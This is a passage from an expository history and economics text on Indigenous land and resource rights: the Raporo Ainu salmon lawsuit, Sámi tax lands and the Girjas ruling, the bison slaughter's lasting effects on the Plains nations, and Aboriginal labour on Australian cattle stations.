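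The same problem affects surveys of how the Ainu have fared. In the Hokkaido government's 2006 survey, 38 in every 1,000 Ainu received welfare, compared with 25 in every 1,000 people in the same municipalities. By 2017 the figures were 36 and 32. The share of young Ainu going to university rose from 17.4 to 33.3 per cent over the same period, while the local average rose from 38.5 to 45.8 per cent. These are large gains, but the number of people the survey identified as Ainu also fell, from nearly 24,000 to about 13,000. If poorer families were more likely to drop out of the count, the real gaps may have narrowed less than it appears.

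### The 2019 law

The Protection Act remained in force until 1997, when a law promoting Ainu culture replaced it. In 2019 Japan passed a broader law, the first to describe the Ainu as an Indigenous people. Its purpose is to let them live with pride in their identity, and it funds local projects. It requires prefectural governors to give appropriate consideration to salmon fishing included in approved local plans, but it does not return land or create a right to fish.

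The government's current measures follow the same pattern. The Cabinet Secretariat's list of them, *個別施策集*, covers education, a national Ainu museum and park called Upopoy, the return of ancestral remains, tourism, living standards and grants. None of its main headings concerns rights to land or fish.

### The salmon case

In August 2020 the Raporo Ainu Nation, a group from the town of Urahoro in eastern Hokkaido, sued the national and Hokkaido governments to confirm its right to net chum salmon in the last four kilometres of the Urahoro-Tokachi River. A 1951 law forbids salmon fishing in rivers without a licence or permit. The suit was the first in Japan in which an Ainu group claimed fishing as a collective right, according to the legal scholar 奥田 (Okuda) in *アイヌ民族サケ捕獲権確認請求事件*.

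Ainu can get permits to fish for ceremonies and to pass on traditional methods. The group told the court that it could take only 100 fish, a limit that needed the consent of the local fishing cooperative. Members had to use a dugout canoe and a traditional spear, and could not share the catch or eat it at home. FCCJ's *Swimming upstream* reports that they considered the line between cultural and commercial fishing unreasonable and wanted to sell salmon and invest the money in their communities.

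The Sapporo District Court ruled against them in April 2024. It held that no group could have an inherent property right to exclusive fishing in part of a public river, according to Jiji Press' *アイヌのサケ捕獲権認めず 民族団体の請求退ける* (2024). The group's deputy chairman complained that the ruling made it sound as though they would catch every salmon. Chiba Nippo's *アイヌ先住権二審も棄却* (2026) reported on 2 July that the Sapporo High Court had dismissed their appeal.

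The High Court accepted much of the group's history. In the judgment, published by the Courts of Japan, the judges recognised the Ainu as an Indigenous people who had lived in Hokkaido before Japan governed it. They found that salmon had been a vital food and that the Ainu had earned income by trading it dried. They also held that Article 13 of the constitution protects the Ainu's right to enjoy their culture, and that lawmakers should give Ainu salmon fishing the greatest possible respect.

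But the judges treated the right to fish a particular stretch of river as mainly a property right, which the constitution leaves to the legislature to define. The group said it was not asking to exclude anyone, but the court answered that a fishing right in a public river necessarily excludes others. The court also noted that the United Nations declaration on Indigenous peoples' rights, which Japan had supported, is not legally binding. It found no discrimination, since the law forbids everyone to fish for salmon in rivers without permission. But the ban took a livelihood from people who had lived off the rivers, while most settlers lost much less.

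The state's best argument was conservation, because salmon caught on their way upstream cannot spawn. Ainu in some inland villages used to take only what they needed before the salmon spawned and make their large catches afterward. The Raporo group, however, wanted to net fish near the river's mouth, before they had spawned. It argued that the state could protect the stock with quotas, closed seasons or limits on fishing along the coast. The court found the existing permit system reasonable without requiring the state to show that these measures would fail.

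The ruling may still help Ainu who apply for permits. The judges said that officials running the permit system must fully consider the continuation of Ainu culture, which they took to include a way of life as well as ceremonies. An applicant could cite that passage to challenge a limit of 100 fish, but the governor would still decide whether to grant the permit.

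## Sámi land rights and taxes in Sweden

Six years before the Sapporo High Court dismissed the Raporo group's appeal, Sweden's Supreme Court upheld a similar claim by a community of Sámi reindeer herders. The Sámi, whom outsiders used to call Lapps, are the Indigenous people of northern Norway, Sweden and Finland and of Russia's Kola Peninsula. Unlike the Ainu, they had a long written record of officials treating particular lands as belonging to particular families. Much of that record exists because the Swedish Crown taxed the Sámi.

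### Furs, fish and contested territory

In the sixteenth century the Sámi lived mainly by hunting and fishing. They kept a few tame reindeer to carry loads, give milk and lure wild ones. Over the next two hundred years, many mountain families built up large herds, which they took to high pastures in summer and down to the eastern forests in winter. Families who stayed in the forest had fewer animals and still lived largely on fish.

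The Crown first taxed the Sámi through traders from the coast. According to Johannes Scheffer's seventeenth-century *The History of Lapland*, these traders paid the king in grey squirrel skins tied in bundles of forty, and an agreement of 1528 doubled the number. Royal officials later took over collecting the tax. From the 1550s, the Sámi gradually came under the state's taxes, trade rules and courts (Panjek, Larsson and Mocarelli, 2017, *Integrated Peasant Economy in a Comparative Perspective*). By the early seventeenth century, each district of Swedish Lapland had a marketplace with a church, where officials gathered the tax and judges heard cases.

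The tax also supported Sweden's claims to territory. Sweden, Denmark–Norway and Russia had no agreed border in much of the far north, and a king who taxed the people of an area could argue that the area was his. Some Sámi paid tax to two or even three rulers. Until the late eighteenth century hardly anyone else lived in inland Lapland, so the Crown needed the Sámi there to have any subjects in the area.

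### Owners or tenants?

By the seventeenth century, single households held much of Swedish Lapland as *lappskatteland*, or Lapp tax lands, which officials listed in their registers. Jonas Persson Gedda's 1671 map shows the borders of 37 of these tracts. Each typically covered several hundred square kilometres and combined fishing waters, hunting grounds and some pasture. Researchers estimate that this land could support 0.04 to 0.06 people per square kilometre, so a tract of 300 square kilometres would have fed 12 to 18 people.

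Local courts, which had Sámi among their lay judges, treated these lands much like farms. Children inherited them, holders sold or exchanged them, and a family could sue a neighbour for fishing in its lake. But a title that holds against a neighbour may be weaker against someone with the Crown's support. Settlers usually won court cases against Sámi.

The legal historian Kaisa Korpijaakko-Labba studied court records from the north of the old Swedish realm, which included Finland. She concluded that until about the middle of the eighteenth century the Sámi had held their tax lands on much the same terms as farmers who owned their land. Those farmers owed tax on their land, which was called *skattejord*, or taxed land, whereas farmers on Crown land were tenants.

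An older view is that the Sámi were tenants with unusually strong rights. Saamelaisensyklopedia's *Land and water rights* summarises the jurist Åke Holmbäck's 1922 argument that a family's right came from a court's decision to assign it the land. The court had to follow the rules of inheritance when assigning land. Holmbäck knew that many Sámi, and even some courts, had spoken of ownership, but he thought they were mistaken.

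The sales and inheritances support Korpijaakko-Labba's view, since a tenant could not normally sell the land. The tax is weaker evidence. On Gedda's map, a household's fishing waters correspond to what it paid, but its pasture and forest do not. After a reform in 1695, officials set the tax for each Sámi village, a group of households that shared a district. According to an encyclopaedia entry from the University of Helsinki, some scholars suspect that the officials simply counted taxpayers or reindeer. If so, the payment was closer to a tax on people than on land.

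### How tax lands became Crown land

The Crown had claimed the northern forests since the mid-sixteenth century, but for a long time it did little to enforce the claim against the Sámi. In 1635, after silver was discovered in the mountains, the official Carl Bonde hoped that Lapland would become "the West India of the realm". In 1673 the Crown issued a proclamation to attract settlers, offering them land, up to thirty years of tax relief and lifelong freedom from military service.

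Few people took up the offer until the second half of the eighteenth century. As farms then spread, county governors began to decide who could use a tax land, which local courts had decided before. The governors approved farms on Sámi hunting and fishing grounds and increasingly described the whole area as the Crown's. There was no single act of confiscation, and in the nineteenth century a Sámi family might still live on its grandparents' tax land, but officials now regarded the family as using state property.

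The historian Lennart Lundmark attributes the change largely to the Crown's interests. In his account, the Crown respected Sámi landholding while it valued Sámi taxes and needed Sámi subjects to support its territorial claims, and officials took less care to respect it once neither mattered much. His argument resembles the broader claim that states neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need.

The timing fits fairly well. According to the Helsinki entry, the Sámi tax gradually lost its relevance as settlement spread, faster in Finland than in Sweden. In 1760 the Crown allowed its bailiffs to consider settlers' use of a village's land when assessing the village's tax. From 1780 the parishes levied their own tax.

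The Crown's territorial interest faded at about the same time. In 1751 Sweden and Denmark–Norway agreed on a border through the mountains, which removed one of Sweden's reasons for wanting Sámi on the land. A supplement to the treaty, known as the Lapp Codicil, made passage more secure for the Sámi whose herds crossed the border every year. They could keep moving in spring and autumn as they always had, and use land and water on the other side for a small fee, even if the kingdoms were at war. But nobody could hold tax lands in both kingdoms, so families with land on both sides had to choose. The negotiators wanted to preserve the Sámi as a people and to settle which king would tax whom.

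### Testing the fiscal explanation

Loss of revenue cannot be the whole explanation. A government that no longer needs a tax may neglect the people who pay it, but it has no obvious reason to take their land. The Crown also gave up revenue to attract settlers, who might pay no tax for decades. It hoped to gain taxpayers eventually, but it also wanted a larger population and people to support its mines.

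Sámi land rights weakened because governors took over decisions from local courts. In a local court, a family could call neighbours who knew its boundaries and appeal to earlier judgments. A governor whose job was to promote settlement had less reason to listen. The fiscal explanation helps explain why the state let governors take over. In *Lapland's Taxation as a Reflection of “Otherness” in the Swedish Realm*, Matti Enbuske asks whether the tax system was meant to colonise Lapland or to protect the rights of the Sámi. It could have done both, because a register that brought a family under the Crown's control also recorded the family's claim to its land.

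Racial doctrine came too late to have started the process. Swedish theories that ranked the Sámi as a lower race gained most of their influence in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, long after officials had begun treating tax lands as Crown property. Contempt for people who did not farm was older and may have contributed earlier. Racial thinking then made it easier to deny that herders could own land or manage it themselves.

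The timing of mining and forestry also only partly matches the loss of Sámi land rights. In the 1630s the Crown forced Sámi to haul ore from its silver mine at Nasafjäll, yet courts went on confirming Sámi families' rights to their lands for more than a century. The timber industry reached the northern forests on a large scale only after 1850. It gave the state a strong reason to insist that it owned the land, but by then the tax lands had lost most of their protection.

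The falling value of Sámi taxes and the fixing of the border best explain why the Crown stopped defending the old arrangement, and the demand for farms explains who gained. The three changes came within a few decades of each other, so no one can say how much each contributed. The comparison with Finland doesn't show this either, since faster settlement may be the only reason the tax lost its relevance sooner there.

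### The grazing law of 1886

The Reindeer Grazing Act of 1886 turned what remained of the families' rights into a collective right. Sámi villages, now called *samebyar*, could graze reindeer, hunt and fish over large areas, but could not let anyone else do so. The power to sell hunting and fishing permits went to county officials. Statens offentliga utredningar's *Utkast ny renmarkslag med författningskommentar* traces these restrictions partly to the paternalism of an 1883 official report.

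In Swedish Lapland, Sámi family lands became a common right on land the state claimed to own, whereas elsewhere commons have often become private property. *From Indigenous private property to full dispossession* uses this history to challenge the idea that individual landownership was foreign to Indigenous peoples.

The law also divided the Sámi, because only members of a village could use the collective right. Most Sámi in Sweden today are not members, although many have ancestors who held tax lands.

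### The Taxed Mountains case

In 1966 Sámi villages in Jämtland and Härjedalen, south of Lapland, sued the state for ownership of their grazing mountains. The mountains were known as *skattefjäll*, or taxed mountains, because earlier Sámi had paid tax on them. In 1981 the Supreme Court ruled that the state owned them.

The court accepted that people could come to own land by hunting, fishing and herding on it, even if they never farmed it. But the villages had to show that their predecessors had used the land intensively enough and largely undisturbed by others, and the court found the evidence insufficient. It also did not accept that the old tax proved ownership. The region had belonged to Norway until 1645, and the court left open whether Sámi further north might have a stronger case.

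The villages did win recognition of something less than ownership. The court held that their right to graze, hunt and fish came from long use rather than from legislation, and that the constitution protected it much as it protected ownership. The state therefore could not take it away without compensation.

### Girjas

Girjas, a village in the far north, sued in 2009 for the narrower right to decide alone who else could hunt small game and fish on its land. At the time, the Reindeer Husbandry Act of 1971 left that decision to county officials. The land covers about 5,000 square kilometres, according to ArcticToday's *Swedish supreme court decision upholds Sámi claims in a key land-rights case*.

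The Supreme Court decided for the village on 23 January 2020 (Högsta domstolen, 2020). It based the right on *urminnes hävd*, possession since time immemorial, rather than on the 1971 Act. Under this old rule, people gain a right to land by using it for so long that nobody knows of a time when they did not. The state could no longer grant permits there itself (Library of Congress, *Sweden*, 2020).

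To apply the rule, the judges had to know who had hunted and fished in the area centuries earlier. Tax registers and court records showed Sámi using and defending the land, with little competition from others. The court inferred that by the middle of the eighteenth century the Sámi had an exclusive right to its game and fish. It also took into account that the Sámi of that time had left few written records of their own.

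The state could still have won by showing that the right had ended later. Allard and Brännström (2021) stress in *Girjas Reindeer Herding Community v. Sweden* that the court made the state prove this, and required "clear and definitive" extinguishment by legislation or expropriation. Officials had sold permits in the area for generations, and the laws since 1886 had assumed they could, but neither the sales nor the laws met that standard. The Crown had taken over the land gradually, and this now counted against the state.

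The judgment required county officials to stop selling permits in the area immediately, and the income now goes to the village. Reindeer herding adds very little to Sweden's economy. Critics often point out that all the villages together have about the same turnover as one fairly successful grocer, while their herding covers about a quarter of the country. Girjas still won because its title did not depend on how much it produced.

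Sámi land rights could last after the Crown lost interest in Sámi taxes because the records survived, the Sámi never stopped using the land, and judges were willing to enforce an old right against their own government. But the Sámi still lost much. Girjas regained control of small-game hunting and fishing after eleven years in court, but the state still claims to own the land, and descendants of tax-land families who do not belong to a Sámi village gained nothing from the judgment.

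### What the legislature has done

In 2021 the government appointed a committee, with members from the parties in parliament, to write a new herding law and find out which other villages had rights like those of Girjas. Its chair, former Supreme Court justice Eric Runesson, describes the work in *Erfarenheter från en nedlagd kommitté* (2026). His staff spent about four months searching the National Archives and the published literature for signs that, between 1500 and 1750, outsiders had competed more for game and fish in other villages' areas than in Girjas's. They found none. Martinsson and Pucher (2022) set out the results in *Samebyars rätt grundad på urminnes hävd till jakt och fiske i Lappland*.

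The committee therefore concluded that the villages in Lapland probably had the same right on state land, but that those in Jämtland and Dalarna probably did not. Renmarkskommittén's *Kort sammanfattning av delbetänkandet* (2023) adds that the right covers all huntable game, including moose. To make the proposal more acceptable, the committee combined the right with a duty to let others hunt in many circumstances.

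The national hunters' association rejected both the proposals and the reasoning behind them in Svenska Jägareförbundet's *Remissvar avseende delbetänkandet Jakt och fiske i renbetesland SOU 2023:46* (2024). Hunters who had bought permits from the county for years had a real interest in continued access, as did other local people. But the state could have tried to lease the hunting rights from the villages. Runesson says this option never got proper attention because many on the committee thought the Girjas right was wrong. Some Sámi criticised him too, because he opposed forcing villages to admit new members.

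In December 2024 the government closed the committee. In February 2026 the Riksdag's environment and agriculture committee reported in *Jakt och viltvård* that the government intended to appoint a new inquiry, and recommended rejecting motions that called for faster action. By late 2026 the Riksdag had not replaced the 1971 Act. The Riksdag could restrict the villages' right, but only within the constitution's limits on taking property.

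Meanwhile the state has prepared to fight other villages in court. It raised the annual budget of the Chancellor of Justice, who represents it in these cases, from about 56 million kronor in 2022 to 73 million in 2025. In its case against Ran, a village in Västerbotten, the state wanted to send the main legal question straight to the Supreme Court, but this required Ran's consent, and Ran refused. In November 2026, Karlgren reported in *Samebyn slåss för monopol* that the state would have to answer all the village's historical evidence in the district court at Lycksele.

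## The Plains nations after the bison

The Sámi lost control of their land over more than a century, and many kept their reindeer throughout. More than twenty Indigenous nations on the Great Plains of North America, including the Lakota (the western Sioux), the Comanche, the Kiowa and the Cheyenne, lived by hunting bison, or buffalo. They lost the herds in little more than ten years. Economists have compared these nations' health, work and income with those of other Native nations from the 1880s to 2019, a far longer series than exists for the San or the BaYaka.

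### Robes, horses and treaties

Bison supplied meat, clothing, tents and tools. Families pounded dried meat with fat and berries into pemmican, which kept for years and could feed them through a bad season. *The Slaughter of the Bison and Reversal of Fortunes* (Feir, Gillezeau and Jones, 2023) cites evidence that the bison nations lived at least as well as Europeans of the time and had clear rules about who owned which hunting grounds. Horses, which spread north from Spanish territory, made hunting so much easier that some farming peoples turned mainly to hunting bison.

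The bison nations also sold buffalo robes, the skins of animals killed in midwinter, with the thick coat left on. People in the eastern cities used them as coats and carriage blankets. Tanning a robe by hand was slow and required the animal's own brain, liver and fat. By about 1850, 200,000 to 300,000 robes a year were going down the Missouri River, according to *Buffalo Hunt* (Taylor, 2011). Traders relied on Native families for much of the hunting and tanning.

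Mounted hunters were also formidable soldiers. Between 1866 and 1868 the Lakota and their allies attacked the forts that the US Army had built along a road to the Montana goldfields, and the government abandoned the forts to get peace. In the Fort Laramie Treaty of 1868 it set aside what is now South Dakota west of the Missouri for the Sioux, and promised not to take any of that land unless three-quarters of the adult men signed. The Comanche, the Kiowa and other southern nations had obtained a similar promise in the Medicine Lodge Treaty a year earlier. The government had offered the Cherokee nothing so generous when it removed them from the Southeast in the 1830s.

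The Plains nations gave up large tracts of land, some of which the railways needed, in return for yearly payments, services and protection for their hunting. But both treaties guaranteed hunting outside the reservations only while bison remained "in such numbers as to justify the chase", so anyone who destroyed the herds would also end that right.

### The hide boom

In the spring of 1871 George Brown, who hunted bison for meat, told some other hunters at a fort in Kansas that his meat was spoiling in the heat. They suggested that he leave it and sell the skins. "What the devil would I do with the hides?" he asked. Skins without their winter coats had been almost worthless, but tanners in England and Germany had just worked out how to turn them into leather tough enough for boot soles and machine belts.

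A hide hunter could now shoot bison at any time of year, dry the skins and ship them abroad without needing anyone to tan a robe. In terms of the bargaining formula, hide hunting reduced what the Plains nations could live on by themselves and let outsiders profit from bison without Native labour.

The slaughter that followed was fast. Taylor estimates that 10 to 15 million bison lived on the Plains in about 1865, while Feir and colleagues use a figure of about 8 million for the start of the slaughter. The southern herd was gone by 1879. In the north the hunt peaked in 1881 or 1882, and the last hides went east in 1884. Two years later the zoologist William Hornaday estimated that fewer than 100 wild bison remained in the Plains states.

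To see how far this exceeded what the herds could bear, Taylor assumes that they could grow by up to 20 per cent a year, and more slowly as they approached the 15 million that the Plains could feed. Yearly growth is greatest at half that number:

$$0.2 \times 7.5\text{ million} \times \left(1-\frac{7.5}{15}\right) = 750{,}000$$

Hunters could have taken 750,000 bison a year indefinitely. The army officer Richard Dodge estimated that they killed nearly three million in Kansas alone between 1872 and 1874.

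Bison hides sold on a world market dominated by cattle hides, and even in the peak year they made up only 3 or 4 per cent of world hide exports. The price therefore hardly fell when hunters flooded the market, so they lacked the usual incentive to hunt less. The price also did not rise later, which would have been a warning that the herds were running out.

American trade statistics did not separate bison hides from cattle hides, so Taylor inferred bison exports by comparing Britain and France, where tanners could use bison, with Canada, where he found no sign that they could. In the two European countries, the American share of raw hide imports was almost nothing before the southern slaughter and rose by nearly 5 percentage points during it. Canada had no matching jump. He estimates from the export records that six million bison hides left the United States between 1871 and 1883. Allowing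 for waste, hunters must have killed almost nine million animals to supply them.

### Soldiers, railways and drought

Many historians have blamed the army for the loss of the bison. Senior officers believed that the Plains nations would not stay on reservations while there were bison to hunt, and the National Park Service (2021) says the army gave hide hunters free ammunition. Taylor replies that nobody has found an order to exterminate the herds, and that records show soldiers killing tens or hundreds of animals at a time.

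The evidence that the government chose to let the slaughter happen is much stronger. In 1874 Congress passed a bill that would have allowed only Native hunters to kill female bison on federal land, but President Ulysses Grant let it lapse unsigned. His interior secretary, Columbus Delano, had written a year earlier that he would "not seriously regret the total disappearance of the buffalo". The government knew how to protect a herd, since it limited the killing of fur seals in Alaska to 100,000 a year.

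The army also opened the hunting grounds to hide hunters. The Cheyenne, Kiowa and Comanche fought and lost what American Heritage's *Prelude To War* (2026) calls the Buffalo War of 1874–75. In the north, according to Taylor, the Sioux kept hide hunters out until the army defeated them in the late 1870s. For several years, the Sioux's ability to fight protected the herd better than the treaty did.

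The railways carried hides and hunters, but they cannot have started the boom, because the Union Pacific had already reached Wyoming by 1867. Isenberg (2000), in *The Destruction of the Bison*, gives more weight to drought, cold, predators and competition from other grazing animals. These may well have thinned the herds before 1870, making them easier to finish off. Native people's hunting for trade also did damage. In Canada, Native and Métis hunters (the Métis have both European and Indigenous ancestors) sold robes and pemmican to the Hudson's Bay Company, and the smaller Canadian herd was gone by 1879, though American hide hunters played no part. On the American Plains, the new tanning process best explains why the killing accelerated when it did, and nobody stopped it because the government failed to protect the treaty hunting grounds.

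### How the economists measured the loss

Feir and colleagues wanted to know how much of the Plains nations' later poverty came from losing the bison. Not every nation that lived among bison relied on them for food. The Mandan of North Dakota, for example, mostly farmed and traded for bison meat. The researchers therefore counted a nation as reliant only if the Smithsonian Institution's *Handbook of North American Indians* lists bison among its main foods.

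The researchers judged the speed of the loss from a map that Hornaday published in 1889, which shows where bison still lived in 1870. Nations that relied on bison and had homelands overlapping that area lost the herds in the rapid slaughter, while those further east had lost them gradually. In the data on nations before 1900, they compared 23 rapid-loss nations with 106 Native nations that had never relied on bison. Both groups had suffered colonisation, so the results measure only the additional harm to the bison nations.

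### Height and child deaths

Children who go hungry or are often ill tend to grow less, so height is a rough record of childhood health. Between 1888 and 1903, a team led by the anthropologist Franz Boas measured about 15,000 Native Americans. Feir and colleagues used the measurements of 8,991 of them, all born after 1850. Men born before the slaughter averaged 171.3 centimetres in the bison nations and 168.6 in the other nations. Women born then averaged 158.8 centimetres in the bison nations and 156.0 in the others.

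The researchers then compared how height changed in the two groups:

$$\beta = \left(H^{\text{bison}}_{\text{after}}-H^{\text{bison}}_{\text{before}}\right)-\left(H^{\text{other}}_{\text{after}}-H^{\text{other}}_{\text{before}}\right)$$

Here $H$ is average height, adjusted for age, sex and other differences. "After" means born after 1886, by which time even the last pemmican would have run out. Subtracting the other nations' change removes whatever affected all Native Americans alike, such as a general decline in health. The result, $\beta$, was a relative fall of 1.8 to 2.9 centimetres, depending on the sample and the adjustments. At the upper end, this eliminated the bison nations' entire height advantage.

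Anyone born after 1886 was still a child or teenager when Boas's team finished its work, so the data don't include their adult heights. But the researchers compared people of the same age, and a second test using modern growth standards also found a decline. The two groups' heights followed similar trends before 1871, which makes it more likely that the slaughter caused the difference. Deaths complicate the result, because if the weakest children died before they could be measured, the survivors would look healthier than their generation as a whole.

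In the 1900 census, mothers from bison nations reported that 76 per cent of their children had survived, compared with 83 per cent for mothers from other nations. After adjusting for differences between the nations, Feir and colleagues estimated the gap at 10 percentage points, and at nearly 16 points among mothers born after the slaughter began. The bison nations also had an unusually high share of girls among people born in these years. Male foetuses and newborns are more likely to die when the mother is badly nourished, so this is further evidence of hunger, though it is statistically weaker.

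### Work and income

For men, losing the bison meant losing an occupation as well as a food supply. Only 52 per cent of working-age men from bison nations reported an occupation in the 1900 census, compared with 87 per cent of other Native men. The adjusted gap was 19 percentage points. A working-paper version, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2022), put it at almost 30, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the adjustments. Men born after the slaughter began, who never had a hunting career to lose, did hardly any better than the rest.

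The census has no comparable figures from before the slaughter, so some other difference between the nations could explain the results for occupations and child deaths. That makes them less certain than the results for height.

The income figures cover Native Americans living on reservations in 1945 and at intervals from 1970 to 2019. Over that period, income per person averaged a fifth to a quarter less in the bison nations than in the others, a difference of about $3,100 a year in 2010 dollars, and the gap did not close. The table shows the gap after adjusting for other possible causes. The percentages are converted from the paper's logarithmic estimates.

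| Also allowing for | Bison nations' income is lower by |
|---|---|
| Nothing but the year | 22% |
| Terrain, size and latitude of the homeland | 18% |
| Nomadism, inequality and early population | 22% |
| Railways, land cessions, settler numbers and forced merging of nations | 15% |
| Battles and distance moved from the homeland | 18% |
| Soil erosion in the 1930s | 22% |
| Value of local crops and livestock | 22% |
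| Land allotment | 21% |
| Self-government | 20% |

Railways, settlement and the other colonial pressures in the fourth row pose the most serious challenge. When the comparison accounts for them, the gap shrinks by almost a third and is only weakly significant. Part of the bison nations' poverty may therefore come from the way settlers and the government took over the Plains.

The Plains might have become poor anyway, since much of the region is dry and far from large cities. White settlement also grew more slowly around the bison nations' reservations after 1890. Feir and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the bison economy, but farmers and manufacturers had other reasons to prefer wetter or more accessible places. However, the income gap persists when the researchers compare reservations within the same state, and the occupation gap in 1900 was even larger when they compared Native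 men with white men living nearby.

### The reservation as part of the cause

After the slaughter, Native Americans could not freely move to where there was work, because they generally needed a government agent's permission to leave a reservation, and agents discouraged leaving. Many bison hunters knew horses and open grassland and might have made good ranchers, but some agents resisted ranching, and few families could borrow the money for a herd. The Bureau of Indian Affairs, which ran the reservations, supplied seed and tools for growing crops.

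In an earlier version of the paper, Feir, Gillezeau and Jones (2019) blamed these federal restrictions for the lasting damage. In the later version, they give more attention to credit. By 1930, men from bison nations were almost as likely as other Native men to work in farming, which the Bureau supported. But they were 11 percentage points less likely to work in manufacturing, mining or construction, and this gap was widest where the nearest bank in 1870 was far away.

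For a bison nation, being twice as far from a bank in 1870 also went with about 10 per cent less income in recent decades, on top of a small effect that distance had everywhere. This evidence is suggestive at best. Banks may simply have opened where business was already good, and when the researchers also allow for population density in 1870, the estimate falls by a third and is no longer distinguishable from zero. They have no records of loans to Native families. Still, any family that wanted to replace hunting with ranching needed money for cattle, and the government offered rations rather than the kind of cash support that Cree hunters in Quebec later received.

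The statistical tests can't fully separate the effects of losing the bison from those of reservation policy. They can rule out a policy that hurt the bison nations only because the government applied it to them more often, but not one that applied everywhere and did the most harm to people who had just lost their livelihood. A ban on leaving the reservation, for example, harms a family with nothing to hunt far more than one with good fields. The study therefore shows what happened when a people lost the bison under those restrictions, but not how they would have fared if they had been free to move, borrow and choose their work.

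### Allotment

Around 1915, the bison nations got a larger share of their income from selling and leasing land than other nations did. They could sell it because the General Allotment Act of 1887, also called the Dawes Act, had broken up land that nations held in common. Its supporters thought private ownership would turn Native Americans into farmers, as Japanese officials later hoped to do with the Ainu.

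The process began when the president chose a reservation for allotment. Officials listed its members and assigned each family head 160 acres (about 65 hectares), with smaller plots for single adults and children. The government then treated the remaining land as surplus, bought it and opened it to settlers. At first it needed the nation's agreement to buy. The Kiowa leader Lone Wolf sued to stop the allotment of his reservation, because the Medicine Lodge Treaty required three-quarters of the men to sign any agreement giving up reservation land. In 1903 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could break the treaty without their consent.

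The government held each family's plot in trust for 25 years, during which the family could not sell it and the state could not tax it. After that, the owner received full title and had to pay property tax. From 1906, officials could end the trust early for anyone they judged competent to manage land. Many owners had little cash, so they sold their land or borrowed against it and lost it to the lender. Others fell behind on the tax, and the county seized and sold their plots.

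Native Americans held about 138 million acres in 1887 and about 48 million in 1934, when Congress ended allotment. Roughly 60 million acres were lost as surplus land, and individual owners lost some 27 million more. Full title let a family sell its land in a bad year, but it also removed the land's protection from buyers, lenders and tax collectors.

Much of the land that stayed in trust became hard to use. When an owner died, the heirs each inherited a share of the whole plot, and their heirs divided those shares again. Some plots now have hundreds of owners, and anyone who wants to build on one or lease it may have to find many of them and get their consent. A 2020 study by the economists Leonard, Parker and Anderson linked this divided ownership to slower development on reservations. In the bison study, which uses data from that paper, Feir and colleagues found that allowing for allotment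 barely changes the income gap. Allotment therefore does not explain why bison nations are poorer than other Native nations, though it may have made both groups poorer.

### The Black Hills

The Sioux had lost their most valuable land even before allotment. In 1874 an army expedition found gold in the Black Hills, inside the reservation that the Fort Laramie Treaty had guaranteed. Miners rushed in, and war followed in 1876. That summer, with many Sioux already living on government rations, Congress voted to stop the food until they gave up the hills. The treaty required signatures from three-quarters of the adult men. Officials collected them from only about a tenth, and Congress took the land anyway in 1877.

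The northern bison had not yet gone, but Sioux families on the reservation could no longer count on them for food. If the herds could still have fed them, the Sioux might have refused to sell the land. But the government controlled the food supply and could use it to set the land's price.

The Sioux sued in 1923, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favour in 1980. It rejected the government's argument that the rations had been fair payment for the Black Hills, and upheld an award of $17.1 million for the land's value in 1877, plus interest, for a total of about $105 million.

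The Sioux nations refused the money because they wanted the Black Hills back, and taking it would have meant accepting that the land was sold. Many Sioux regard the hills as sacred and say they were never for sale. The money has stayed in a government account, where interest has raised it to well over a billion dollars. Several of the reservations entitled to a share remain among the poorest places in the United States.

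## Aboriginal workers on Australian cattle stations

Few of the men who had hunted bison on the Great Plains found work with the cattle that replaced the bison, but cattle owners in northern Australia depended on the people whose land they had taken. From the 1880s to the 1960s, Aboriginal people did most of the work on cattle stations (ranches) in the Northern Territory and in the Kimberley, the far north of Western Australia. Most of those jobs then disappeared within about ten years, and thousands of people also lost their homes.

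### Rations for labour

The first cattlemen used violence when they thought it necessary. *Noonkanbah, a History* dates the seizure of one stretch of the Fitzroy River, in the Kimberley, from the 1880s to the 1930s. But the cattlemen also needed workers, and white stockmen cost far more, so Aboriginal survivors could stay on their land as cheap labour. In Tasmania, where sheep farmers had convict labour, the colonists removed almost all the Aboriginal people.

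Stations had few fences, and the largest covered more than two million hectares, so stockmen had to find the cattle before they could round them up. Castle and Hagan (2001) explain in *The ‘freeing’ of unfree labour* that Aboriginal workers suited the owners well because they knew the country and could track animals across it. They also wanted to travel for ceremonies in the wet season, when the owners had little work for them and were glad not to feed them.

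A station camp usually held a whole community. Some worked with cattle or in the owner's house, and everyone else shared the rations of flour, tea, sugar, beef and tobacco. Regulations in the Territory set a wage of five shillings a week, but an employer could pay nothing if he maintained the worker's relatives. By 1941, hardly any employers were paying wages. V. G. Carrington, whom the federal government sent to investigate in 1945, concluded that only the right to quit distinguished most of these workers from slaves. Many could not use that right, because the next settlement was far away and police helped employers bring back runaways.

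Wages rose slowly after the Second World War. The table gives men's weekly rates, taken from Castle and Hagan and from a talk by the historian Fiona Skyring (2009). "Keep" means food and lodging. Australia replaced each pound with two dollars in 1966.

| Place and year | Aboriginal stockmen | White workers |
|---|---|---|
| Northern Territory, 1949 | £1 with keep, after three years' experience | Almost £8 without keep |
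| Kimberley, 1951 | 15 shillings with keep | £10 8s with keep |
| Kimberley, 1968 | $6 to $20 | $38.90 to $41, less $9.41 for keep |

Station owners said they also fed the workers' families. Skyring calculates that the gap of more than £9 a week in 1951 equalled about three old-age pensions, so rations for a few elderly relatives would have been worth far less.

### The Berndts and McGrath

In the 1940s the British company Vestey's, which held some of the largest stations, hired two young anthropologists, Ronald and Catherine Berndt, to find out why its Aboriginal workforce was shrinking. The historian Ann McGrath explains in her *Book Review* of their work that the Berndts thought the company wanted to improve living conditions, but soon realised that it mainly hoped they would help it recruit people who still lived in the bush.

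Between 1944 and 1946 the Berndts studied six stations and, for comparison, the camps of Aboriginal people who worked for the army. Maddock (1989) stresses how great the contrast was. The army fed its workers properly, limited their hours, paid them and gave them medical care. On the stations, food and housing were so bad that many people did not want families. In *Where were the Aborigines?*, Wootten (2016) reports that the anthropologists summed up a common attitude as "Why should we have children? They are a drag on our scanty rations." The Berndts finished their report in 1946, but it reached the public only in 1987, as *End of an Era*.

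*Born in the cattle* (McGrath, 1987), published in the same year, gave a much more favourable account of what Aboriginal people had made of station life. They were proud of their skill with horses and cattle, and they used the work to stay on their own land with their kin. A reviewer discussed the two books under the title "Tolerance, Fortitude and Patience", a phrase from the Berndts. McGrath objected in *Born or Reborn in the Cattle* that station people would never describe themselves in such passive terms.

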